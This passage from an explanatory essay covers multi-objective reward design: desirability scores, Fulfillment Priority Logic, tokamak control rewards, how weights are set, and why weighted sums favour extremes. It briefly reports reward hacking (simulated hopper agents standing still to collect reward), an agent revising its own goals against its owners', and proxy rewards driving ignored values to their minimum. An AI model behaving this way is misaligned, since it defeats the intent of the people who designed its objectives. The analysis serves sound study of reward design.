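Frommann turned each cost c into a score of 1 − c² for the desirability method and combined the scores by a weighted geometric mean. This rule avoided the extremes, because one of the scores is 0 there, and mostly chose points close to the balanced option. He also tested an achievement function, which minimises the largest weighted cost and so works like a weighted minimum. It reached almost the whole front. He added 0.001 times the weighted sum to the largest cost, mainly to break ties. A pure minimum needs a similar tie-breaker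 because it ranks scores of 0.4 and 0.4 equal to scores of 0.4 and 0.9.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of multiplying from the effect of the curves, because the weighted sum used raw costs while the geometric mean used curved scores. The plain average of the curved scores is 0.68 for the balanced option and 0.5 for each extreme, so summing them would also rank the balanced option above the extremes here. Frommann deliberately left out such variants to keep the weighted sum in its basic form.

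His last method replaces the formula with verbal rules. Under the first rule, the result is undesirable if either cost is undesirable. Under the second, the result is desirable if both costs are close to those of a chosen reference option. With only the second rule, the selected option followed the reference along nearly the whole concave front. With both rules, the first acted as a veto and nearly erased the preference expressed in the second. The choices collapsed to a narrow cluster around the balanced option, almost exactly as they did under the first rule alone.

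Frommann concludes that no method is best in general. His fronts have only two costs on identical scales, so they give little evidence of how often the differences matter in practice. In one real case, the thermal spraying study, engineers wanted a hard coating and little wasted powder, and the weighted sum found only solutions at the ends of the front. The setting with the highest overall desirability had a predicted hardness of 724, against a target of 725, and a deposition efficiency of 67.4%, against a target of 70%.

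### Writing the combination as a logical formula

Designers can often say in words how objectives should combine, for example that they want both of two objectives met, either of two others, and fuel economy once the rest is in order. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) proposes a small language for writing such statements as formulas. Each objective has a score from 0 to 1, called its "fulfillment", and the designer connects the scores with AND, OR and a priority offset.

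AND is a power mean with k at or below 0, so a low score on one objective pulls the result down sharply. For OR, the formula first subtracts each score from 1 to get a shortfall, then combines the shortfalls with AND, and finally subtracts the result from 1. In the greenhouse, "water OR food" with k = 0 gives

1 − √((1 − water score) × (1 − food score))

A day with a perfect water score gets a 1 whatever happens to the food.

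El Mabsout and colleagues tried the operators on a toy problem in which raising one score lowers the other. AND led to a compromise. OR raised the score that began slightly ahead and lowered the other, and a plain average did much the same. This similarity is expected, because the formulas for AND and OR both reduce to the arithmetic mean at k = 1. A designer who uses a plain average therefore cannot specify whether the agent should achieve both objectives or just one.

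The priority offset makes an objective less urgent by raising its score. With an offset of δ, a score d becomes (d + δ) / (1 + δ). An offset of 0.5 turns a score of 0 into 0.33 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged. If the greenhouse designer gives food this offset and takes the minimum, the two scores are equal at 4.29 hours of pumping instead of 3.75, with levels of 42.9 for water and 34.3 for food. A positive offset also removes the objective's veto, since its adjusted score can never be 0.

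El Mabsout and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly any one objective can be doing. If n objectives have an overall score of y and k is negative, no single score can be below

(n(y^k − 1) + 1)^(1/k)

With two objectives and k = −2, an overall score of 0.9 means that each objective scores at least 0.83. (The paper's worked example gives 0.38, which is the formula's result for an overall score of 0.5.) This minimum falls as objectives are added, and with ten objectives it is only 0.55 for the same overall score.

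They built a learning algorithm around these formulas and tested it on four simulated control tasks. One is a lunar lander. Its standard reward is the sum of terms for distance, speed and angle, 10 points for each leg that touches the ground, small penalties for using the engines, and 100 points for landing or −100 for crashing. In their version, the agent must be near the pad AND very near it AND have its legs down AND have landed AND save fuel. The three middle conditions have an offset of 0.1 and fuel has an offset of 0.5, so the agent learns to approach the pad first and to save fuel last.

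They compared their algorithm with DDPG, which it extends, and with SAC, TQC and CrossQ. They trained their algorithm on the formulas but judged all five by the standard rewards. In the lander task, their algorithm reached 200 points after 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ and 128,000 for DDPG. With the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it reached 2,000 points after 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for CrossQ and 154,400 for DDPG.

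The hopper's standard reward also shows what can go wrong with a sum. At each step it is 1, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An agent can collect about 1,000 points by standing still, and agents trained without the formula often did so. El Mabsout and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their formula requires every part of the leg to move forward, and it gives standing still a score of 0.000038. After 48,000 steps, agents trained with the formula averaged 2,289 points on the standard reward, compared with 750 for agents trained without it.

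It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the power mean. The formula for the hopper also includes a separate speed score for each part of the leg, which the standard reward lacks, so the agents using the formula had a more detailed description of the task as well as a different way of combining its parts. The researchers also report that the algorithm's final performance is lower than its rivals', so its advantage is in learning quickly.

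An agent that concentrates on its weakest objective needs accurate estimates of the scores, because it will concentrate on the wrong objective if it misjudges them. In a hopper test designed to provoke such mistakes, the average error in the estimated scores reached 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra training term that pulls the estimates towards the scores the agent obtained reduced the error to 0.146.

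### Many targets for one plasma

Nuclear fusion researchers had used similar combinations a few years earlier. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They then ran the policies on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, where the policies set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The plasma had to have the right electric current, position and shape at the same time.

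The researchers turned each error into a score from 0 to 1 and combined the scores with either a geometric mean or a soft version of the minimum. Some objectives had to be combined in two stages. The outline, for instance, has 32 target points, whose errors they first merged into one. They chose these methods because improving the worst score raises the combined score most, while improving the others still raises it somewhat. In a test of basic control, they aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the outline within 2 cm. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm.

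Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, set out to make the control more accurate by changing the rewards. Their soft minimum is a weighted average in which the weights depend on the scores themselves:

overall score = Σ wᵢ dᵢ exp(αdᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(αdᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the score of objective i, wᵢ its weight, and α a number the designer chooses. If α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. If α is strongly negative, low scores get nearly all the weight. With equal weights, the greenhouse scores of 1.0 and 0.1 combine to 0.55 when α is 0 and to 0.11 when α is −5.

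Tracey and colleagues point out that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve any score but the worst. Under their formula, improving a better score can even reduce the reward. With α at −5, scores of 0.5 and 0.1 combine to 0.148, but scores of 1.0 and 0.1 combine to 0.110. No power mean has this defect. The effect is small next to the reward for improving the worst score, and people still use the formula. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* uses it with α at −5 to combine three scores for the plasma's shape and position, and *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) uses a function of the same kind for the plasma current and six measures of shape and position.

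Tracey and colleagues also varied the "good" and "bad" reference values of the curves, which score 1 and 0.1 respectively. The original values for the outline were 0.005 and 0.05, apparently in metres, so any error under half a centimetre scored 1. They tried a narrower curve with a good value of 0 and a bad value of 0.025, on which an error of half a centimetre scores only 0.71.

In a simple task, holding the plasma in its starting shape, the narrower curve reduced the average outline error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm over five training runs. With the original curve, the error ended just outside the range that earned a full score, as we would expect if the agent had little to gain from further precision. The error in the current also fell slightly, so the agent did not trade it for a more accurate outline. Narrowing the curve gradually during training gave an error of 0.49 cm, no clear improvement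 on the original. The researchers suspect that the agent's estimates of future reward did not adjust quickly enough as the curve changed.

In a harder task, the policy had to form two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out, and bring them together. This time, the researchers narrowed the curve for the X-points' position.

| Training | Error in current | Error in outline | Error in X-points |
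|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 0.85% | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm |
| Original curve, trained for longer | 0.50% | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm |
| Original curve, then the narrow one | 0.72% | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm |
| Narrow curve from the start | 6.14% | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm |

Switching to the narrow curve after ordinary training cut the X-point error by 57%. Longer training on the original curve reduced it much less, so the change of curve accounted for most of the gain. Results for the current and the outline were slightly worse than with longer training alone. Those differences aren't statistically significant, but they are consistent with a trade-off between the objectives.

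Training on the narrow curve from the start made all three errors worse, including the one it was meant to reduce. The agents typically failed to bring the second X-point into position. On the narrow curve, a misplaced X-point scored close to 0 wherever it was, so the agents had little indication of which way to move it. The soft minimum compounded the problem by letting this low score dominate the total, so improving the outline hardly changed the reward. A more accurate outline might have helped the agents discover how to place the X-point.

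## What a weight means and how weights are set

The designer of the greenhouse applies weights to scores, and each score depends on where its curve starts and ends, so equal weights do not necessarily mean that two objectives matter equally. With limits of 20 and targets of 60, one more unit of water or food adds 1/40 to its own score. If both weights are 0.5 and the designer averages the scores, a unit of water is worth exactly as much as a unit of food.

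Suppose the designer then lowers the limit for water from 20 to 0, to give the agent some credit for the first few units. A unit of water now adds only 1/60 to the water score, so a unit of food is worth 1.5 units of water, although both weights are still 0.5. To restore the old rate, the designer would have to raise the weight on water to 0.6 and lower the weight on food to 0.4.

### Weights as exchange rates

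If the curves are straight and the designer takes a weighted average, one unit of food is worth this many units of water:

(food weight / food range) / (water weight / water range)

The range is the distance from the limit to the target. On a bent curve, the trade-off rate also changes with the level, because the slope changes. Under a geometric mean, the rate also depends on both scores.

Changing a range can change the best way to spend the day, even if the weights stay the same. When an hour of planting yields 6 units of food, six hours of pumping are best with either water range. If better seeds raise the yield to 7 units, moving an hour from planting to pumping takes 0.175 off the food score. With the original range, that hour adds 0.25 to the water score, so the agent still pumps for six hours. With the wider range, it adds only 0.167, so the agent pumps for about 1.4 hours and ends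 the day with 60 units of food and 14 of water, which is too little water to keep the plants from wilting.

### Asking about the swing

Decision analysts use a method called swing weighting, in which the designer compares improvements across each objective's full range. The designer imagines a day on which every objective is at the bottom of its range, here 20 units of water and 20 of food, and decides which one to raise to the top first. If it is food, the swing in food from 20 to 60 gets 100 points, and the designer scores the swing in water relative to that, say at 60. Dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 for food and 0.375 for water.

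If the water range later widens to 0–60, the swing in water grows by half. A designer who values each unit of water the same as before should now give the swing 90 points, which changes the weights to 0.53 for food and 0.47 for water. A designer who had only said that food is "somewhat more important" would have no reason to change the weights.

When ranges change, people tend to adjust their judgements of importance less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber reported this in 1993, after changing the ranges in an experiment. So it is safer to ask people about specific amounts than about importance, and to ask again whenever a limit or target changes.

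### When scores may be added

Even well-chosen weights are no use if the scores shouldn't be added in the first place. Keeney and Raiffa set out the conditions for adding them in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. One is that the trade-off between any two objectives must not depend on the level of a third. If the greenhouse owner can spend delivery points on bottled water, a day with many deliveries makes pumping less urgent, and no fixed weight on water is right for every day. (With only two objectives there is no third to check, and the theory needs a different condition.)

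A stricter condition applies when outcomes are uncertain. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether water and food both score 1 or both score 0. In a second gamble, it decides which of the two scores 1 while the other scores 0. Each objective has an even chance of a full score in both gambles, so any weighted sum gives the two gambles the same expected score. It therefore cannot represent the preference of a designer whose crop needs both and who would choose the first gamble, or of one who mainly wants to avoid a day with neither and would choose the second.

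The designer can often fix this with one more term. Keeney and Raiffa show that adding the product of the two scores is enough if attitudes to gambles on water alone don't depend on the food level, and vice versa. With weights of 0.2 for water, 0.2 for food and 0.6 for the product, the first gamble averages 0.5 and the second 0.2.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) raises the same difficulty for cars. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, a sum of progress and safety could be the wrong form. The paper also shows that a linear desirability function can mislead even with a single objective. If a car earns credit in proportion to the distance covered, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and his co-authors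 say they would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

### What published driving rewards would accept

The same paper has a useful way to find out what a set of weights implies. Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes of a car journey: the car arrives safely, crashes halfway, or stays parked. They then find the probability p of arriving safely at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

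value of parking = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

For example, suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, a trip that ends in a crash loses 900, and a parked car earns nothing. Then p is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, those ten trips cover 95 km, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more than 95 km per crash. A designer may think 900 points is a severe penalty even if they would never accept a crash every 95 km.

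Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine published rewards. Seven of them give a higher total to driving than to staying parked, even if the trip is certain to end in a crash. Even the most cautious of the nine gives a higher total to driving when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The benchmark is rough, since they multiplied the crash rate for that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But errors of that kind are small compared with a factor of 2,000.

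The practical argument for light penalties is that an agent that drives badly and is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to leave the parking space. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The published rewards did not include this second stage, so the weights that helped the agent learn also defined good driving.

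### Trial and error

Designers mostly set these weights by trial and error. All eight teams that explained their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

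Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people, most of them graduate students, set rewards for an agent. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

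For 53% of the participants, the four numbers failed to describe the task, meaning that for at least some placements of the food and water, the policy that earned the most reward did worse at staying fed than the best possible policy. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink for the whole session, even though they look sensible as a ranking of how good each condition is. The agent collects 0.3 repeatedly at the water, whereas walking to the food risks a run of steps at −1. Drinking therefore crowds out eating, even though the task has only two objectives.

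Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to the habit of setting each number by asking how good a condition is. In their study, 83% of participants did this, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time. The agent receives the number at every step it spends in the condition, so the number's effect depends on how many steps the agent can spend there.

Tuning also fits a reward to the algorithm used to test it. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. They changed the discount factor, which sets how much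 later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

### More recent evidence on tuning

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether better feedback helps people set weights. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of the lunar lander's reward, whose features are on such different scales that equal weights don't work. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips. An expert had marked the better landing in each pair. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave to each clip. Six also saw a score, from −1 to 1, for how well those totals agreed with the expert's choices.

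Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is barely statistically significant, and with groups this small the true difference could easily be much larger or smaller. The work remained tedious for everyone, with participants adjusting their weights 44 times on average if they had the score and 50 times if they didn't.

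Raising an objective's weight may not produce more of that objective. The weights determine which policy would earn the most reward, but training may not find that policy. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a sequence of work. A reward that gave syntax 60% of the total weight led to a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward tested. The weighting failed completely with one language model, Llama, and partly worked with another, Qwen. The researchers suspect that the uneven weights made the reward less informative and training less stable.

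Some tasks, however, tolerate a wide range of weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports tests on simulated arm movements, with rewards that combine distance to a target, a bonus for success and sometimes a penalty for muscular effort. Without the effort penalty, changing the weight on distance by a factor of a thousand made hardly any difference. With the penalty, the balance between the weights mattered, and too large a weight on effort made the arm fail the task. This is what we would expect if weights act as exchange rates, because getting closer to the target and earning the bonus require the same movement, which leaves little to trade, while saving effort requires moving less.

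### From objectives to fitted weights

Shi and Knox's framework is meant to replace the tinkering with a procedure. After turning objectives into measurable outcome variables, the designer removes duplicates. If the greenhouse reward scores both the water level and the number of unwilted plants, it counts water twice, which gives water a larger effective weight than the designer wrote down.

Shi and Knox have the designer draw a diagram of which variables cause which. The reward can leave out a variable if it already accounts for all of that variable's direct causes. For example, if the water level is the only cause of wilting in the diagram, a reward that includes the water level can leave out wilting. An algorithm then finds the minimum-cost set of variables that accounts for everything the designer wants covered. But this rule lets a cause stand in for the effect the designer cares about,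 so if the diagram omits a plant disease that also causes wilting, the agent will be indifferent to the disease.

The last step fits the weights to the owner's hypothetical choices. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the raw water and food levels, with weights that add to 1. The first question could be whether the owner would rather have 10 more units of water or 10 more of food. If the owner chooses water, the weight on water must be above 0.5. The next question offers 10 units of water or 30 of food, and if the owner now chooses food, the weight must be below 0.75. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With more objectives, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each question cuts through the middle of it. Shi and Knox show that the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the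 number of objectives.

Because the questions are stated in amounts, they avoid the trouble with ranges. The answers also can't contradict each other, since each question concerns something the earlier answers left open. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it means a careless answer goes unnoticed. If the owner misreads the first question, the rest of the search covers the wrong half. The method also assumes a weighted sum, so any diminishing returns must already be built into the variables.

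Shi and Knox prove results about their algorithms but report no experiment, so their paper doesn't show whether people can answer such questions well. The closest test is in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), whose method also chooses features first and then fits weights to hypothetical comparisons. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a few features as short programs, with a plausible range for each. The method then generates outcomes within those ranges and collects judgments of which of two is better. It selects pairs that differ in at most two features and whose answer is most uncertain.

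They tried it in simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. Each simulator had two "true" rewards for the method to recover, and they scored each learned reward, again from −1 to 1, on how well it ranked 500 simulated runs. For the insulin reward that puts health risks first, a language model answered the comparisons after reading a realistic description of the aims, and the learned reward scored 0.85. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. A far more detailed description, based on the code of the true reward, didn't help the direct approach, which then scored 0.21. The new method also did better in nearly all the other comparisons, but it did worse in one of the traffic tests.

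These results suggest that a series of small comparisons can recover a trade-off that is hard to write down all at once. They don't show that people can supply the comparisons, because all the answers came from language models or the true rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also judged the rewards only by their rankings and did not train agents on them.

### Options that resist a common scale

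All these methods assume there is a right exchange rate to find. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that sometimes there isn't one. His main example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but he didn't find them equally good either. A test for this is to improve one option slightly. If the two had been equal, he would now prefer the improved one. If he still has no preference after learning that he could do slightly more good in the war, the options are incommensurable.

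A weighted sum gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. This means a weighted sum can't represent a hard choice. The Pareto front doesn't identify hard choices either, because it also contains easy ones. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on the front.

This matters for fitted weights because, under one of the two fitting methods that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, the answer "equally good" requires the two options to have exactly the same total reward. Someone who picks that answer because the choice is too hard unintentionally sets a precise exchange rate.

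One reply to Wang is that the agent has to act anyway. Governments put prices on things that many people think have none. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues suggest using such figures to express every part of a driving reward in money, so that the designer can add the parts without weights. The public can at least dispute an official price, unlike a weight that an engineer adjusted until the car drove well. But this reply doesn't address Wang's objection, because Wang accepts that an agent can always pick something and objects that it cannot tell when it is merely picking.

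Wang proposes giving the agent several sets of weights, each defensible, and letting it state a preference only when every set gives the same ranking. In the original greenhouse, suppose the owner would accept any weight on water from 0.3 to 0.5. Four hours of pumping give scores of 0.5 for water and 0.4 for food, and five hours give 0.75 and 0.25. With a weight of 0.3 on water, the four-hour day wins by 0.43 to 0.40. With a weight of 0.5, the five-hour day wins by 0.50 to 0.45. The agent should therefore treat this as a hard choice. One extra unit of food on the four-hour day doesn't settle it, as the test requires, but more than four would.

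The agent could then ask the owner or choose at random. Wang also considers letting it revise its own objectives, as a person might after long thought, but warns that this could lead it to pursue goals its owners don't share. Asking is practical when hard choices are rare and slow, as they might be in a greenhouse, but a car in traffic cannot stop to consult its passengers. Wang hasn't tested the proposal, and it requires the designer to decide what range of weights counts as defensible. The agent will miss choices that people find hard if the range is too narrow, and will keep asking the owner about easy ones if it is too wide.

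## How a weighted sum lets one objective take everything

The greenhouse agent that maximised the average of its two scores stopped pumping after six hours, but only because the water curve was flat above 60 units. Many designers skip the curves, multiply the raw amounts by weights and add them up. Each extra unit of water then adds the same amount to the reward, however much water the agent already has.

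Give water a weight of 1 and food a weight of w. A day with p hours of pumping and 10 − p hours of planting earns

10p + 6w(10 − p) = 60w + (10 − 6w)p

The number in the last bracket is the gain from moving one hour from planting to pumping. It does not depend on p, so the tenth hour of pumping is worth as much as the first. The gain is zero when w is 10/6, or 5/3, and every split then earns the same reward. The agent pumps all day if w is below 5/3, where the gain is positive, and plants all day if w is above 5/3, where the gain is negative.

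If yields are fixed, the agent spends every hour on the job with the highest product of weight and yield, however many objectives there are. Deliveries earn 1 point an hour. If water and food both have a weight of 1, the agent makes no deliveries when the weight on a point is below 10, and delivers all day when it is above 10.

This makes it hard to find a balance by trial and error. A designer who tries a food weight of 1.6 gets a day without food, raises the weight to 1.7, and gets a day without water. Only a weight of exactly 5/3 allows a balanced day, and at that weight every split of the ten hours earns the same, so the agent may choose any of them. Small changes in the greenhouse can have the same effect. At a weight of 1.6, an hour of planting earns 9.6 and an hour of pumping earns 10, so if wear reduces the pump's output to 9.5 units an hour, the agent spends all ten hours planting.

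Such a switch hardly changes the reward. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, point out that under a weighted sum, a small error in an agent's estimates can reduce its reward only slightly. This is an advantage for training, but near the tipping point, a day without food and a day without water can earn almost the same reward.

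Even an objective with a small weight can dominate the total reward if the agent can earn from it at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pursue a final goal with a large reward M or stay at an intermediate goal on the way. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to many steps with little reward. If the designer also gives a reward of M/20 for each step at the intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average reward is to stay there. For example, if M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the final goal once every 100 steps, the final goal yields an average reward of 10 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal yields 50.

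Sometimes an all-or-nothing answer is right. If the greenhouse owner sells everything at fixed prices and needs only the money, the most profitable day is all pumping or all planting. The weighted sum gives the wrong answer when the owner needs some of both and the hundredth unit of water is worth less than the first.

### Curves that share out the hours

Suppose the reward adds the logarithms of the two amounts, with equal weights. If q is the number of hours spent planting, the agent maximises log(10p) + log(6q). The first term rises at a rate of 1/p per hour of pumping, and the second at 1/q per hour of planting. The reward is highest when these rates are equal, so the agent spends five hours on each task and produces 50 units of water and 30 of food. The yields don't affect this split, because log(10p) equals log 10 + log p, and log 10 is constant. If food has a weight of w and water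 keeps a weight of 1, the agent pumps for 10/(1 + w) hours, so it divides the day in proportion to the weights.

Square roots also flatten out, but more gradually, and the yields still matter. The table gives the best number of pumping hours for several food weights.

| Food weight (water = 1) | Raw amounts | Square roots | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 1.6 | 10 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
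| 1.7 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The step from 1.6 to 1.7 that turned the whole day around now moves about a quarter of an hour or less.

All the balanced days in the table satisfy one condition. If the best split gives some time to both jobs, then

water weight × slope of water curve × pumping yield = food weight × slope of food curve × planting yield

If the best day includes both jobs, extra time on either one must add the same amount to the score, or the agent could gain by moving a few minutes from one job to the other. With equally weighted logarithms, the slopes at 50 units of water and 30 of food are 1/50 and 1/30, and multiplying by the yields of 10 and 6 gives 0.2 for both jobs. With raw amounts, the slopes are always 1, so the gains stay at 10 and 6 however the agent divides its time, and the best day is spent entirely on water.

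The condition can also hold at the worst possible day if the curves are convex. If the designer rewards the squares of the two amounts, for example, it holds at 2.6 hours of pumping. That day earns about 2,650, compared with 3,600 for planting all day and 10,000 for pumping all day, so the agent does best by spending the whole day on one task.

### When the front bends inward

Until now, an hour of planting has yielded 6 units of food whatever the agent did with the rest of its day. Suppose instead that the agent spends two hours moving its equipment whenever it changes jobs, and that it can choose between three plans. A day of pumping gives 10 useful hours of pumping and none of planting, written (10, 0). A day of planting gives (0, 10), and an evenly divided day gives (4, 4).

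All three plans are on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum selects the divided day, just as none selected a compromise on Frommann's concave front. With weights of a and 1 − a, the plans score 10a, 10(1 − a) and 4, and one of the first two is always at least 5. Without the loss from changing jobs, the divided day would be worth (5, 5) and would tie with the others at equal weights. It would have to be worth more than that to win outright for some choice of weights.

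On a chart with pumping on one axis and planting on the other, plans with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving this line outward, without changing its slope, to the last plan it touches. The plan at (4, 4) lies on the origin's side of the straight line joining the other two plans. The moving line therefore reaches at least one of them after it passes (4, 4), whatever the weights.

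Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, argued geometrically that changing the weights reaches every part of the front only if the front is convex. They were minimising costs, so a convex front bulges towards the better options. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, applied the point to learning agents and built three test problems with known fronts, so that researchers could check which policies an algorithm missed. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared several algorithms in simple environments and concluded that scalarisation functions often fail to approximate the front accurately.

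Concave curves can make the divided day score highest, but only if they bend enough. With square roots and equal weights, it scores 2 + 2 = 4, while either extreme scores 3.2. With a power of 0.9 instead, the divided day scores 7.0 and the extremes 7.9. The exponent has to be below about 0.76 here, and it would have to be lower still if the divided day yielded less of each objective. The highest-scoring day can therefore be one with no food, even when every objective has diminishing returns.

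Another solution is to alternate between jobs. An agent that tosses a coin each morning to choose one job for the whole day averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4). Ding and colleagues acknowledge that combining policies in this way avoids the problem, but they study only policies that always act the same way in the same situation, because some applications require them. In the greenhouse, surplus water on one day can't make up for a shortfall on the next, so the coin toss leads to disaster every day even though the average is good.

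Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers have misidentified the problem with the weighted sum. They prove that for agents that act indefinitely and may choose at random, the set of achievable average results is convex, so every point on the front is optimal for some weights. The problem is finding weights that lead the agent to a particular point. Almost all weights select a corner of the front, where the agent doesn't randomise. The points between two corners are optimal only at one exact ratio of weights, where they all tie, just as every split of the greenhouse day tied at 5/3. Even a tiny error in that ratio sends the agent to a corner.

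Their remedy is to add a strongly concave term to the reward that depends on how the agent spreads its choices, such as entropy, which is highest when the agent picks each option equally often. Suppose the greenhouse agent chooses a job at random each hour, with no penalty for switching, and receives the entropy of its choices as a bonus on top of the weighted sum of raw amounts. It then pumps for 73% of its hours at a food weight of 1.5, 50% at 5/3 and 31% at 1.8, instead of switching abruptly from always pumping to never pumping. At a food weight of 3, it pumps for only 0.03% of its hours, because the bonus is tiny compared with the difference in reward. The designer can make the bonus larger, but this also makes the agent's choices more random everywhere.

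Lu and colleagues report that an algorithm built on this idea matched or beat the best existing methods on several simulated robot tasks, and that its results varied less between training runs. The added term makes compromises easier to find, but it contains no information about how much water the plants need.

### An objective missing from the sum

An objective that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so its side of the condition is always zero. Using curved functions for the other objectives doesn't change this. An agent that maximises only the logarithm of the water level still pumps for ten hours, because the tenth hour adds a little to the score and planting adds nothing.

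Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model how bad such an omission can get. A person's utility, a measure of how good they find the state of the world, rises with each of its L attributes. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can all be at once. The designer gives a robot a proxy reward that rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

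Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This is because if an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This may not do much harm. In the greenhouse, the food level can't go below zero, and an owner with a full larder might not mind one day without planting.

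Their second theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. The resource constraint is C(s) ≤ 0, and U(s) is the person's utility in state s. The theorem requires the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u to be compact (closed and bounded) for every utility level u. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that violates the constraint or has utility below u. When this holds, and an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below u, whichever J attributes the designer chose and however low u is. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

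To see why, suppose we consider only the states with utility of at least u, for any level u. By compactness, one of these states has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by giving up a little more of an ignored attribute. The states with the highest proxy value overall, which the robot is looking for, must therefore have utility below u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the greenhouse, where the resource is time, this is the slope of the owner's utility multiplied by the yield. The compactness requirement holds if utility and resource use both add up across attributes, each attribute always uses some minimum amount of resources per unit, and its sensitivity never increases as its level rises and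 eventually falls towards zero. The diminishing returns that make balance valuable to the person therefore also make it dangerous to omit an attribute. The robot keeps adding to attributes that the person no longer cares much about increasing, and takes resources from others that matter more as they shrink.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can total at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens if the proxy contains any other pair.

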